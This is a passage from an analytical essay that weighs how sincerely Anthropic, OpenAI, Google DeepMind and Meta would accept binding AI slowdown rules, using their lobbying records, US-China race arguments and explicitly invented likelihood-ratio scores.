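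Anthropic talks about China at least as much. Its representative Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). In July 2026, days before he signed the employees' letter, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the US, as Willison noted on his blog. But Anthropic has mostly used the argument to ask for export controls on chips, and less often for relief from domestic rules. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, turning away paying customers.

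The policies a company requests on China are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than how often it mentions China. A company using China as an excuse to avoid regulation will ask for fewer rules at home. A sincere company might ask for chip controls, but so might one that would like weaker foreign competitors.

Countries can race and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But if executives keep telling politicians that coming second would be a disaster, politicians will be less willing to risk it. After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

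### Could a lead make agreement possible?

Amodei replies that America's lead gives it time to be careful, and that chip controls protect that lead. mtslive goes further in *America First*, asking whether the US could slow down without China's agreement, since no other country can currently produce a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one.

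The argument is easy to put in numbers. Measure progress in months of work at America's current speed. If the lead is *L* months, and American and Chinese labs move at fractions *a* and *c* of that speed, then

lead after *t* months = *L* − (*c* − *a*) × *t*

If the lead were 8 months and American labs slowed to half speed while Chinese labs moved at full speed, American labs would stay ahead for 16 months, which falls within the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If chip controls held Chinese labs to three quarters of full speed, the lead would last 32 months. It could last longer still if Chinese labs progress partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

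A lead may give the leader time without producing an agreement, however. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

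In a simpler calculation, chip controls can make restraint the better choice for China. Suppose that overtaking the US would be worth 10 to China, a catastrophe −10, and joint restraint 1. If sprinting has a 40% chance of overtaking and a 20% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 4 − 2 = 2, so China sprints. Chip controls that halve the chance of overtaking reduce that value to 0, and China should prefer restraint. Convincing China that a catastrophe would be worth −20 has the same effect. But if the controls also persuade China that an agreement would keep it in second place forever, joint restraint might be worth −1 to it, and it would still sprint.

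The other difficulty is verification. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference if the Chinese and American governments both let them in.

A company that believes America can safely slow down for a year can't consistently say that China makes it too dangerous for an American law to delay a model by a few months. This is true whether or not an American lead persuades China.

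## Combining the evidence for each company

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of a company's positions gives one ratio for its whole record, provided each position adds new evidence. Suppose three positions have ratios of 1.5, 4 and 0.5. Their product is 3, so someone who began at even odds that the company is sincere ends at 3 to 1, or 75%.

But suppose the 1.5 is for endorsing a bill and the 4 is for spending money on the campaign to pass it. One decision by the company's head of policy may have produced both, and multiplying them would count that decision twice. If we count only the stronger of the two, the product is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the result is 67%.

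Dropping the endorsement entirely is a little crude. The exact method is to estimate how likely a company was to endorse the bill once it had decided to spend the money. If that probability is 0.95 for a sincere company and 0.90 for an insincere one, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and the result is 68%. Many positions on AI bills share a cause, such as a general preference for federal law, so a long list of positions often contains less evidence than it seems to.

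### The record so far

Where possible, the table gives the position a company took while the outcome was still open. The entries for Illinois's SB 315 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill and that the CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it. The index's July 2025 edition lists the groups linked to Google and Meta that opposed New York's RAISE Act.

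| Proposal | Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Restraining | Cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Moratorium (2025) | Bare moratorium | Opposed | Similar request | Reportedly backed | Reportedly backed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Transparency | Endorsed | Sought alternative | No position | No position |
| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | Restraining | Critical | None known | Groups opposed | Groups opposed |
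| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Voluntary | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Illinois liability shield (2026) | Liability | Opposed | Backed | None known | None known |
| SB 315 (2026) | Audits | Endorsed | Endorsed | Group opposed | Group opposed |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Restraining | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Power to block in own plan (2026) | Company proposal | Yes, limited | No | Hassabis: eventually | No plan |

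Only three of the nine rows cover restraining rules that legislators proposed. Anthropic came closest of the four companies to supporting one, in a letter to Newsom about SB 1047 that did not ask him to sign the bill.

### Scoring Anthropic and OpenAI

Reasonable people can disagree widely about this record, so the next table scores it for a charitable reader and a sceptic. Each ratio compares a company that would accept a binding rule that slowed both it and its rivals with a company that would not, whether because it wants to shape the rules or evade them. All the numbers are invented to show which disagreements matter.

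| Observation | Anthropic, charitable | Anthropic, sceptical | OpenAI, charitable | OpenAI, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Relief from state laws, 2025 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Transparency, audit and liability bills | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Own federal proposals, 2026 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| No known position on the FRONTIER Act | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
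| **Product** | 9.7 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| **Probability, from 50%** | 91% | 23% | 39% | 2% |

The third row groups several bills because they test much the same thing. The charitable reader thinks OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 cancels out its support for a liability shield. OpenAI's numbers in the second row are closer to 1 than they would be if that row were considered alone, because its 2025 request for relief from state laws repeated the argument it had already used against SB 1047.

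The readers disagree most about each company's own federal proposals. The charitable reader's number for Anthropic is more than three times the sceptical reader's. The charitable reader relies on the June framework and Amodei's November essay. The essay's ideas include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such a wait would delay Anthropic's own development of new models.

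The sceptic relies on Anthropic's leaked October draft because it is the only one of these documents written as a law, and it let the government stop a model only over an imminent risk. The sceptic can add that a company risks little by publishing an essay whose proposals are unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

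SB 1047 is the next largest source of disagreement, and that disagreement is also about the power to stop a model. If the sceptic accepted the charitable numbers for Anthropic in these two rows and changed nothing else, their probability would rise from 23% to 70%. Changing how much credit Anthropic gets for endorsing SB 53 would hardly affect it.

The same two rows matter most for OpenAI, but accepting the charitable numbers for both would raise the sceptic's figure only from 2% to 14%. The charitable reader credits OpenAI for asking for mandatory rules and for shared standards on when development should stop. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also published a measure of its base models' progress to help with pacing, and has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. The sceptic replies that these steps are voluntary and that OpenAI's 2026 requests to Congress didn't include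 giving anyone outside the company the power to block its models.

Both readers put Anthropic well above OpenAI. Someone could reverse the ranking by reading OpenAI charitably (39%) and Anthropic sceptically (23%), but would have to justify holding the two companies to different standards.

Putting the figure at 2% is also much too confident, because small errors multiply. If each of the sceptic's five numbers for OpenAI should be 1.5 times as high, their product should be 7.6 times as high, or about 15%.

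### Google DeepMind and Meta

The answer for Google DeepMind depends mostly on whose positions count. Hassabis's July plan allows for a coordinated slowdown, but Google, which owns his lab and employs the lobbyists, opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws. Suppose Google's lobbying has a combined ratio of 0.2, and Hassabis's plan would have a ratio of 3 if it were company policy. Counting both gives a probability of 38%, while counting only the lobbying gives 17%.

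The lower figure is probably closer, since Google has not adopted the plan as its own. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed the same gap and described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy". Google could close much of that gap by endorsing a bill with the powers Hassabis described.

Meta has never claimed that it would slow down if everyone had to, so it makes no sense to score its sincerity, but Meta is useful as a comparison. If a company that makes the claim lobbies just as Meta does, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the claim about what that company will do.

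In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google were hard to tell apart from Meta. All three opposed SB 1047 and either asked for relief from state laws or reportedly lobbied for it. Anthropic differed from Meta on both. OpenAI has since moved away from Meta by endorsing SB 315 and asking Congress for mandatory rules. The four companies still look the same on the FRONTIER Act.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Meta's open-weight models gave it extra reasons to oppose some rules.

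### Conduct before and after June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans for federal rules eight days apart in June 2026, so the start of that month is a natural place to divide the record. The first three rows of the scoring table cover conduct before or around then, and the last two cover conduct afterward. The charitable reader would put Anthropic at 84% based on the earlier conduct alone and 64% based on the later conduct alone. For OpenAI, the figures are 32% and 57%.

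So most of the difference between the companies comes from the earlier period. This is true of their actual positions as well as the invented numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on the moratorium and the Illinois shield, but both have since asked for federal rules, and neither has publicly taken a position on the FRONTIER Act.

How much should the earlier conduct count after a company changes its position? One way to discount it is to raise its combined ratio to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

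overall ratio = (earlier ratio)^*w* × later ratio

If *w* is 1, the past keeps its full weight, and if *w* is 0, it counts for nothing.

| Weight on earlier conduct | Anthropic, charitable | Anthropic, sceptical | OpenAI, charitable | OpenAI, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*w* = 1) | 91% | 23% | 39% | 2% |
| Half (*w* = 0.5) | 81% | 25% | 48% | 8% |
| None (*w* = 0) | 64% | 26% | 57% | 23% |

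Whoever forgives OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 because it is old must also reduce Anthropic's credit for opposing the moratorium a year later.

How much a company's past lobbying should count depends on which of its positions have changed. OpenAI used to object to state laws on principle but has since endorsed several, so its old objections to them should count for considerably less. But it hadn't asked for an outside body to have the power to block models in 2024, and it still hadn't in September 2026, so its record on that point should keep its full weight. Anthropic has since proposed a narrow version of the injunction power it criticised in 2024, so that objection should still count, but for less.

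A change of position is also weaker evidence when politics alone could explain it. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also puts the number of Democratic House seats in the new Congress at 250 or more. A company that expects some kind of law has good reason to sound helpful, whatever it wants. A position that a company first takes after the November election should therefore count for less than the same position taken a year earlier.

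The companies can still improve their scores quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The draft comes closer than any proposal in the table to the coordination defense's condition that everyone has to slow down. If endorsing it had a likelihood ratio of 7, as in the earlier example of a restraining rule that could pass, an endorsement from Anthropic would raise the sceptic's figure for the company from 23% to 68%.

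A ratio of 7 may be too high, though, because Trump opposes binding AI rules and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. With a ratio of 3, the sceptic would end up at 47%.

### What the published scorecards measure

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch tracked AI companies' safety practices, reviewed their policy advocacy in September 2025. He used only public information, covered the main American bills and the EU's AI Act, and gave his verdict in words instead of grades. He judged that every US frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that strong regulation wasn't under consideration anyway. He suspected that the companies were even more hostile in private.

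The review usefully separates strong regulation from weak. Stein-Perlman's impression was that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to matter much, although he deferred to experts who thought better of them. But he didn't define strong regulation or say how he measured the degree of opposition. His verdict also fits awkwardly with his own list, where Elon Musk of xAI endorsed SB 1047, the strongest of the American bills he covered. The review is more than a year old, so it doesn't cover the companies' 2026 proposals.

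The Future of Life Institute's index is more systematic. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

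Lobbying is one of ten indicators in an area called information sharing, and it is not graded separately. The other indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and how it reports incidents. For the whole area, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and Meta got a D+.

These grades are very weak evidence about lobbying. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, but if one expert weighted all ten equally, changing a company's lobbying mark from an A (4.0) to an F (0) would move that expert's score for the area by 0.4 points. Even if every expert did the same, the overall score would move by less than 0.07. OpenAI, for example, got a B−. On the index's scale, a B company "publicly supports most safety initiatives while maintaining some self-interest", yet the report describes OpenAI's stance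 on safety regulation as comparatively hostile.

The evidence sheet is more useful than the grades, but it has mistakes and gaps. It lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, but according to the reviewers' summary, OpenAI opposed the bill. Most of the lobbying entries repeat the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute had already set out many of the same positions in a July 2025 table covering the EU's AI Act, state bills and preemption.

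The institute isn't a neutral observer either. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53 and that OpenAI subpoenaed. This doesn't show that she graded unfairly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much hers affected the results.

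News coverage concentrated on the overall grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic, a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the finding that these companies and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. The reviewers wanted those promises to hold whatever competitors did, so they marked companies down partly for adopting the coordination defense, which doesn't test whether the companies mean it. A company could get a poor grade for refusing to pause alone and still be willing to pause with everyone else.

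The two assessments aren't independent evidence, so agreement between them adds little to what either shows alone. The institute names Stein-Perlman's projects among its inspirations, and both assessments rely on many of the same letters and news reports.

### Common errors

Many arguments about the companies' records treat support for weak laws as a strong test of sincerity, even though nobody could use those laws to delay a model. They usually do this by counting endorsements, as in "the company has supported four AI bills". If each endorsement of a transparency law has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, four of them raise a 50% probability of sincerity to 84%. But a company that merely wants to shape the rules may be just as likely to endorse these laws as a sincere one. In that case each ratio is 1, and four endorsements leave the probability at 50%.

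People also treat a company as if it had one mind, for example by attributing to it something that one person did. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, avoid this mistake by naming Greg Brockman among the super PAC's original funders. The index lists his donations under OpenAI's lobbying but notes that OpenAI denies directly funding any super PAC. The opposite mistake is to credit a company for what its executives say but let it disown them when they become inconvenient. If Hassabis's plan counts in Google's favour, Brockman's donations should count against OpenAI.

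It is easy to reach a preferred conclusion about a company by choosing cases after seeing how they turned out. From the same table of proposals, a defender of Anthropic could accurately cite SB 53, the moratorium and the Illinois shield, while a critic could accurately cite SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the October draft. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answered that at other times it hadn't, and that sometimes it had no choice. Analysts can avoid selective evidence by first setting a rule for which cases to include, such as every bill aimed at frontier developers that passed at least one chamber, and then reporting all of them.

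The last error is to accept any conduct as consistent with the claim. A defender can say that a company supported a bill because it was sincere, opposed one because it was badly drafted, or stayed silent out of tact. Critics make the same mistake when they call Anthropic's support for a rule an attempt to capture regulators and its opposition an attempt to escape regulation. Neither the defender nor the critic can name anything the company could have done that would have changed their mind.

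The remedy is to write down the prediction before the company acts. A charitable reader might predict that Anthropic will publicly back the limits on the growth of capabilities in the SAFE AI Act, and agree to lower their estimate if it doesn't. The prediction has to match what the company promised. For instance, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently in the United States. Anthropic could oppose it without breaking its promise, because it has said only that it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily, on conditions that include labs in other countries.
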